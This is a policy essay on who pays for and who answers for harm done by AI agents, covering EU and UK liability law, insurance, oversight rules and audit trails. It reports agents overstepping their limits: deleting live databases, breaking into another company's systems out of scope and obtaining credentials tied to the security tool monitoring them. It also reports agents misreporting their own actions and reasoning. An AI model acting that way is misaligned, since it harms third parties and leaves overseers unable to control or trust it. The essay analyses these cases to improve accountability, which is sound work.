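| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| Injures a worker in a warehouse | Yes |
| Deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes |
| Deletes photographs that a free backup restores | Probably not, because the family has lost no money |
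| Ruins a laptop that a freelancer uses for work and at home | Yes, for the laptop |
| Deletes the client files on that laptop | No, because the data has a professional use |
| Deletes PocketOS's bookings | No |
| Refunds £9,000 of the lamp seller's money | No, because the loss is purely economic |

The European Union says it excluded professional data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. That is a real concern when one faulty update could delete files at thousands of businesses. But the exclusion means the directive does least for the kind of harm that operational agents have most visibly caused. Companies can still sue for negligence or breach of contract under national law.

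The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped with such claims. It would have covered fault-based claims by any kind of victim, for any loss that national law recognised. In some cases it would have let a court presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive AI liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new law that also covered testing and development, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act. But that Act mainly sets duties for companies and does not give victims a general right to compensation.

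Governments must put the product directive into national law by 9 December, and many have been slow to do so. Reed Smith found in August that three of the 27 member states had finished, twelve had draft laws and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law will let German consumers claim for lost data, Nicolas notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

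An EU directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company until a member state has adopted it into national law, so an Austrian claimant may have to use the older law for now. People harmed by agents that were already on sale will also have to use the older law, unless a later update or continued learning changes the agent so substantially that the law treats it as a new product.

### One-third of a fatal crash

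In Benavides v Tesla, an American jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal reports. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

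In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible. The law firm Hanson Bridgett sets out the damages.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Tesla's 33% of that $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $242.6 million |

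Tesla did not have to pay McGee's share because Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own percentage of the fault. Under the EU directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, so a manufacturer in Tesla's position would have owed all of the compensation. It could then have tried to recover part of it from the driver. This would have better protected the victims if the driver couldn't pay, though European courts usually award much smaller sums and rarely award punitive damages.

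Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the damages Tesla was ordered to pay. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But punitive damages are a judgment on Tesla's own conduct, which McGee's negligence does not excuse. Tesla maintained that Autopilot was never a substitute for an attentive driver, but Hanson Bridgett notes that the company made bold claims when describing the system.

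Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that it would "chill innovation" and "harm road safety" (Fortune, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August, according to the latest available listing.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia want that court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If this means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million.

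The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups object to any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A cloud host could likewise defend immediate deletion as standard practice if most of its competitors offered no delay. Judge Learned Hand rejected that kind of defence in 1932, in a case about tugs without working radios. He treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

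### Britain's authorised companies

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of the responsibility before any crash. A self-driving car needs government authorisation, and a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity. The person in the driver's seat, or *user-in-charge*, cannot be prosecuted for offences such as careless driving that result from how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over when the car signals them to, provided it gives them enough time, as the Act requires.

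The Act grants this immunity only when the car is legally allowed to drive without the person's supervision. It would not have covered Vasquez, because Uber's test car had not been authorised to drive itself, or McGee, because Autopilot required the driver's constant attention.

Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and may then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove a defect or wait for the manufacturer and software supplier to settle who was at fault. The government said in 2025 that it planned to fully implement the later Automated Vehicles Act 2024 in the second half of 2027.

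A similar system for operational agents would need a counterpart to authorisation. Car owners must already have insurance, and cars perform a fairly well-defined task, whereas a coding agent may edit a web page in the morning and have access to a hospital's database in the afternoon. Authorisation would be easier for a narrow use, such as refunds below £100, with the developer's limits switched on. The developer could accept responsibility for that use and leave the deployer responsible for anything beyond it.

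### Contracts that return the loss to the customer

Without such a law, the deployer depends on what its supplier has agreed to pay. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms in 2025 generally limited each company's liability to what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. The terms also excluded lost profits and lost data. Both companies promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims, but not against an agent's mistakes in a customer's systems.

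A deployer that pays £500 a month could therefore recover at most £6,000 of a £500,000 loss, and possibly nothing if it lost only data and profits. Large customers may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms.

A supplier can defend these limits. It charges the same subscription whether the agent edits a hobby website or a payroll system, and often cannot see what the customer has connected. The customer can keep backups and restrict permissions. But the supplier writes the default settings, and a low limit gives it little financial reason to make them safer. Contracts could keep the low limit for losses caused by permissions the customer granted, and raise it when a safeguard the supplier advertised did not work.

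Banks can use similar terms with their own customers. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who gave an agent their banking credentials would bear the resulting losses, ActuIA reports. The bank did not choose the agent and may be unable to tell the agent's login from the customer's. But the warning leaves the loss with the customer, who is probably least able to test whether the agent is safe.

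A contract binds only those who agree to it. The travellers who lost their bookings at PocketOS had never accepted Cursor's terms or Railway's. The law can also override a contract's terms. Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. In English law, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and most other exclusions in its standard terms must be reasonable.

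### What insurers cover

Insurance can pay for losses that a deployer can't afford, but insurers wrote many existing policies without agents in mind. Standard general liability policies in the United States cover bodily injury and damage to tangible property, which does not include electronic data. They would usually exclude a deleted database, whether a person or an agent deleted it. Cyber policies are more likely to cover lost data, but some cover only attacks by outsiders. Those might not cover a case like PocketOS's, where the agent used a valid token. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and professional policies against the new EU rules.

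Some insurers now explicitly exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would remove coverage for claims arising from almost any use of AI under professional and directors' liability policies. A deployer may not discover such a change until it renews its policy or makes a claim.

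Other companies sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that cover losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. If an insurer asks about permissions and backups when setting a price, the deployer has a reason to fix them before anything goes wrong. The deployer still needs to bear part of each loss, since a company with full cover has less reason to be careful.

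Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a £100,000 loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing around £10 million in total. If all the companies use the same AI model and the losses come from a single fault in it, the insurer can expect to pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. The average annual cost is still £10 million, but far fewer insurers could survive a £1 billion loss in one year.

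### Strict liability or fault

Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for an agent pays for the harm it causes, even if they took reasonable care. The European Union calls liability without fault "the sole means" of fairly dividing the risks of modern production. Critics, including Tesla in a motion, argue that heavy liability discourages innovation. Neither side provides measurements of these effects for AI agents, so the case for each position rests mostly on arguments about incentives.

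The company in the earlier example could spend £1,000 a year on having an engineer confirm deletions, which would halve the expected harm from £10,000 to £5,000. The table shows what the company can expect to pay each year, including the cost of the step, if all the harm falls on outsiders, no delay is available, and victims can always prove that a confirmation step was missing.

| Rule and company | Without the step | With the step |
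|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, ample assets | £10,000 | £6,000 |
| Strict liability, assets of £80,000 | £1,600 | £1,800 |
| Fault, ample assets | £10,000 | £1,000 |
| Fault, assets of £80,000 | £1,600 | £1,000 |

A company with ample assets adds the step under both strict liability and the fault rule. The poorer company can pay at most £80,000 of a £500,000 loss, so under strict liability it saves money by leaving the step out. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem in 1986. The fault rule gives the poorer company more reason to add the step, because a careful company owes nothing. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem if insurers sell the cover and charge less to customers who add the step. The EU directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

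The fault rule's advantage depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. If they could do so only half the time, the poorer company would expect to pay £800 without the step and would skip it under this rule too. Victims of an agent may find it hard to discover who chose its permissions or what it would have cost to restrict them. Under strict liability, they avoid most of that inquiry but still have to prove that the agent caused the loss.

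The fault rule also gives a careful company too little reason to ask whether it should use the agent at all. The company pays nothing towards the £5,000 of expected harm that remains after it adds the step. If the agent saves it £2,000 a year, the company will use it even though outsiders lose more than the company gains. Strict liability would make the company take that harm into account when it decides whether to use the agent.

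Making employers strictly liable for harm by AI agents but not by employees could discourage automation that makes people safer. Suppose employees doing a job cause £20,000 of harm a year, but victims can prove negligence for only a quarter of it, so the employer pays £5,000. An agent doing the same job causes £10,000 of harm a year, and strict liability makes the employer pay all of it. The employer then saves £5,000 a year by keeping the employees, who cause twice as much harm. Applying the same rule to both would remove this incentive, but legislators who want stricter rules for AI rarely propose them for employees too.

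The law must also settle how much of the harm developers and deployers each pay for. A developer can test a model across many customers and correct a fault for all of them, but only the deployer knows which systems its agent can reach. Deployers would have less reason to restrict permissions if developers alone had to pay. If the whole bill fell on deployers instead, the limits in their suppliers' contracts would often stop them from passing on the cost of a defective model. When a third party is harmed, a better arrangement would let the victim claim in full from the deployer, which is usually easier to identify, and let the deployer recover from the developer if the product was at fault. This would work only if the law prevented standard contract terms from blocking the deployer's claim.

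Businesses that deal with each other can agree in advance who bears a loss, so the case for strict liability is weaker between them. The lamp seller could, at least in principle, choose another marketplace or negotiate over refund losses. Hugging Face had no such opportunity with OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. If that framework imposed liability without fault, a victim like Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving what anyone at the AI company knew. Such a rule should discourage little useful automation, since few legitimate deployers need an agent that breaks into other people's computers without permission.

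## Oversight, named persons and records required in advance

Under a strict liability rule, Hugging Face could receive compensation without anyone finding out who restarted OpenAI's tests. Other rules apply before anything goes wrong. They require or encourage an organisation to put someone in charge of a system and to keep records of what it does.

| Rule | Who is put in charge | What they must be able to do | What follows a failure |
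|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People chosen by the deployer | Understand, override and stop the system | A fine for the company |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Whoever the organisation chooses | Approve serious or irreversible actions | Nothing under the framework, though ordinary law applies |
| UK senior managers regime | A named manager, usually approved by a regulator | Run an area of the business and take reasonable steps to prevent breaches | A personal fine or ban, besides any penalty for the firm |
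| US Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials, then commanders and operators | Refuse a weapon; exercise judgment over its use | No penalty of its own, though military law applies |

### Which agents the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act reserves its oversight duties for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and affects its safety. The second is AI for listed uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* explains. The duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

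An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who receives a public benefit would normally be high-risk. An agent that issues refunds, edits a company's software or repairs its servers normally would not, unless it helps keep critical infrastructure such as a power grid safe. The lamp agent, PocketOS's coding agent, Kiro and OpenAI's prototype would therefore probably not have been high-risk, so the EU's most detailed oversight rules would not have applied to them even if those rules had already been in force. OpenAI's prototype might also have been exempt because the Act excludes most research and testing before a system's release.

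A system's classification depends on the purpose its provider describes, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret that purpose broadly. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent screening job applicants. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by giving an ordinary agent a high-risk purpose, as the marketplace would if it used its complaints agent to choose new staff. The guidelines are a draft and will not bind the courts, but they could bring many general-purpose agents within the Act.

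Companies cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding an approval step. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a reason to exempt them.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

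Several of these abilities assume a system that gives advice or works slowly. Nobody can reverse a deletion that leaves no copy, and a stop button would have been little use during the nine seconds of the PocketOS incident. The Act could still help with fast agents, because it requires oversight measures to suit the system's autonomy and risks, and lets providers build them in. A provider could reasonably argue that an overseer of a fast agent needs a spending cap or a delay more than a stop button. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest requirement, since training and instructions did not prevent the bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

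Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. A company could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching these duties.

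The word "authority" rules out assigning oversight to a junior employee without the power to stop anything. However, the overseers need not be senior, the company need not publish their names, and it pays any fine. IAPP describes deployers who wrongly assume that compliance is the vendor's job and who cannot show how they used, monitored and logged a system.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's framework covers the operational agents that the EU's list mostly omits. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

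IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and suggests that reviewers give written reasons for the riskiest decisions. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action. People should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, and the organisation should record each delegation of access. At PocketOS, such a record could have listed the token's full powers if Railway had made them clear to the person completing it.

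The framework includes an example from the accounting firm PwC, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is responsible for making sure the agents are suitable for the work and properly overseen. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the agents, and employees check each draft before using it. The technical team also manages changes to the underlying model, so employees do not have to notice them. With responsibilities divided this way, someone investigating a bad report would know whom to ask about each decision.

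IMDA also wants organisations to audit their reviewers by measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean reviewers approve everything, or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A reviewer who knows about the measurement could also reject a few harmless requests to look attentive. Planted errors are a better test because the organisation knows which actions should be rejected.

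### Britain's senior managers

UK financial regulation does most to make individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, a regulator must usually approve a person before they take a senior post. The firm must also give the regulator a statement of what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban them, but only if it proves that the manager did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

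In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of those regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure the bank obtained enough evidence that its main IT supplier was ready. A manager who connects an agent to live systems based on the developer's assurances could face the same criticism.

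Firms must certify every year that people in certain roles below senior manager are fit to do them. One of these roles covers anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm or monitors whether it still complies with the rules. This is close to what is needed for operational agents, because it identifies the person who let the system act as well as the people who work with it each day.

The regime has no separate role for AI, so firms must fit agents into existing responsibilities. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. Without that guidance, a manager may not know how much testing counts as reasonable, and might ban a useful agent or collect paperwork mainly for self-protection.

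### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention need senior approval once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

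This arrangement records who allowed the system to act alone. Amazon never disclosed this about Kiro's role, nor did OpenAI about the restart. The arrangement does not settle who is responsible for each attack. People who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

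The directive does not define an appropriate level of judgment. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2016 US statement described the phrase as deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. In the article's example, a brigade sends drones against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original order still covers a search for individual tanks, or whether the commander would be responsible if that search led to an unlawful attack. The same problem arises when a business agent acts on an old approval after circumstances have changed.

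In June 2026 President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reports in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Senator Mark Kelly has added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep authority over lethal force with people, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). Congress had not finished work on the bill by early December.

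The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon. It would not require approval for a military agent that broke into computers as OpenAI's agents did, however much damage the agent could do.

### What an audit trail must hold

Naming people in advance is of limited use if nobody can later establish what each of them decided. To reconstruct the chain from a decision to its effects, an audit trail needs at least the following:

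- *The request*, in its exact words, with anything attached to it and the identity of whoever made it.
- *The standing instructions* and the version of the model in use at the time.
- *The permissions in force*, meaning what the agent's credentials actually allowed, and who granted them.
- *Approvals and thresholds*, including what the approver saw, how long they took, and who last changed the rule for asking them.
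- *Actions and effects*, including the exact commands, the replies from other systems, and what changed as a result.

Suppose that an agent deletes a company's live customer records on 9 June. The full audit trail contains five relevant entries.

| Date | Entry | What an investigator might conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | An administrator labels a storage volume "old test data", though it holds live records | The agent deleted live data for no reason |
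| 1 June | A team leader lets the agent delete any volume | The agent got round a restriction |
| 8 June | The head of operations raises the approval threshold from 50 to 70 | The checking software failed |
| 9 June, 11:02 | An engineer asks the agent to "free up space on the test server" | The engineer asked for the deletion |
| 9 June, 11:04 | The checker gives the deletion a risk score of 62 and lets it through | Nothing checked the deletion |

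The entry for 8 June changes the result most. Without it, an investigator who finds a threshold of 50 in the company's manual will think the checker should have held a command scored at 62 and blame its supplier. The entry shows that the checker worked as configured, and the head of operations has to explain the change. A human reviewer might have approved the deletion anyway, but the head of operations removed the reviewer's chance to refuse it.

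Even this log does not record why the head of operations raised the threshold. Perhaps a director had demanded a shorter queue and refused to pay for more reviewers. A useful record of a change would therefore include the reason for it and the name of anyone who ordered it.

The AI Act would not guarantee such a record. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep those logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A manager's change to a threshold, or an administrator's label, may never appear in the AI system's own log. The label in the example was also more than six months old when the agent acted on it. Records of permissions and settings should therefore be kept for as long as those permissions and settings remain in force, plus some time for an investigation.

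Longer records are riskier to keep because they may contain customers' personal details, and a log of every command may include passwords. Recording what changed is often sufficient, without keeping the full contents of every file the agent read.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked PocketOS's agent why it had deleted the database, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane's post called this a written confession. Parts of the reply can be checked, such as the wording of a rule or the command the agent sent. The claim that it guessed is much harder to check, because a model asked about an earlier action generates a new answer from the text it is given, including the record of what it did and the question. An angry question about broken rules is likely to produce an apology for breaking them, whatever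 led to the deletion.

AI models can misdescribe how they reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the model's computation estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

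A second Anthropic paper from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested the reasoning that models write before they answer by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. IMDA cites this paper when it warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain an agent's actions.

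These models are now old, and self-reports are not always wrong. In another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity, and the best models correctly reported it about 20% of the time. That is far too unreliable for deciding whom to dismiss or sue. In the Replit case, the agent was wrong even about a simple fact. It told Lemkin that the deleted database could not be restored, but he then restored it.

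Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it may have influenced the action. What it contains is more reliable evidence than what it omits. METR found that OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, which is some evidence that they recognised this. If the transcript had contained no such remark, that would not show that they had failed to recognise it.

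Investigators can get stronger evidence by rerunning the agent from the same starting point and changing one thing at a time, as the UK AI Security Institute did after its own incident. In the invented case, suppose the agent deletes the volume in 40 of 100 runs when the label is "old test data" but in only two of 100 when it is "live records". That would show that the label affected the decision, whatever reason the agent gives. This method requires an audit trail complete enough to recreate the original conditions.

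An agent's confession also tends to end the inquiry too early. Medsker and Virmani describe "autonomous behavior" as a terminal explanation, one that seems to account for a failure without identifying anyone responsible, and a confession can have the same effect. PocketOS's agent could not explain why Railway's token had such broad powers, because it had no part in that decision.

### Who holds the records, and who investigates

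The evidence about one action is usually spread among several companies. In a case like PocketOS's, the deployer has the request and its own files, the maker of the coding tool may have the agent's session, the model's developer may have a record of what the model generated, and the cloud host has the commands it received. Each of these companies may also be suspected of causing the harm. A deployer can ask for access to the others' records in its contracts, but a small deployer may not get it, and a harmed third party has no contract to rely on.

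A company can protect its logs technically by sending each entry at once to storage that neither the agent nor its operators can change. It can also add to each entry a code computed from the previous one, so that later alterations are detectable. The agent must have no access to this system. At OpenAI, agents obtained credentials connected with the security tool that had raised the alert about them. These methods protect only the entries that the company recorded.

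FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that audit trails show what really happened, but what they show depends on who chooses which parts to examine. OpenAI and METR, for example, agreed on a scope that left out decisions by OpenAI's managers. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system would also normally be the first to investigate a serious incident. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

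The NTSB is a useful model for an independent investigator. It can demand evidence, and Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise government regulators. Its findings on the Tempe crash covered Uber and Arizona as well as the operator. An equivalent body for AI agents could find out who set the permissions and who ignored an alert, then publish its findings so that other companies could correct the same weakness.

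Independent investigations have drawbacks. The Tempe investigation took 20 months, and a company might replace its model several times in that period. Few people outside the AI companies understand these systems well enough to investigate them, and there are too many small failures for one body to examine. The body could limit itself to cases that harm outsiders or involve a loss of control, and publish early warnings before its final report. Companies could investigate smaller incidents themselves if they had to keep the records for later checks.

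An investigation meant to prevent accidents also differs from one meant to punish. People speak more freely if their statements will not be used against them, which is one reason US law bars the use of NTSB reports in damages claims. A named person would therefore also have to answer to another body, such as a regulator or a court, and that body would need its own access to the original logs.

### When naming someone is fair

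A serious objection to naming a responsible person is that it creates a scapegoat. The company gains someone to dismiss, and the people who decided the budget and deadlines escape attention. Medsker and Virmani argue that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on hidden work by people such as junior operators on short contracts, who are exposed to liability when the systems fail. If the marketplace named the employee on the complaints desk as the "responsible human" for its refund agent, it would create a moral crumple zone in advance.

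But leaving everyone unnamed doesn't protect that employee. If a company has assigned no responsibilities before an accident, it can choose whom to blame afterwards, and the last person to touch the system is the easiest choice. A record made in advance can show that somebody else controlled the limits. Naming people in advance also lets them refuse the role, or ask for the powers it requires, while the company still needs their agreement.

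Ghanem would leave people with the power to specify and halt a system as well as accountability for it. A person who has only the accountability is in the scapegoat's position. For the duty to be fair, the named person needs the power to:

- refuse or postpone the agent's deployment
- set and reduce its permissions, spending limits and approval thresholds
- stop it immediately without asking anyone
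- see its full logs, test results and earlier incidents
- obtain enough time, staff and money to do the job
- record an objection and send it to the board if a superior overrules them

If a superior overrules the named person, responsibility for that decision should move to the superior. The named person should have to take reasonable steps, as under the UK regime, but not guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The company should also remain liable. TSB's fine was nearly 600 times Abarca's, so naming an individual did not spare the bank a large fine.

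At the marketplace, the right person would be the operations manager who can limit the number of refunds, provided that manager can also switch the agent off during a busy sale. If only the sales director can switch it off then, the record should name the sales director for that decision.
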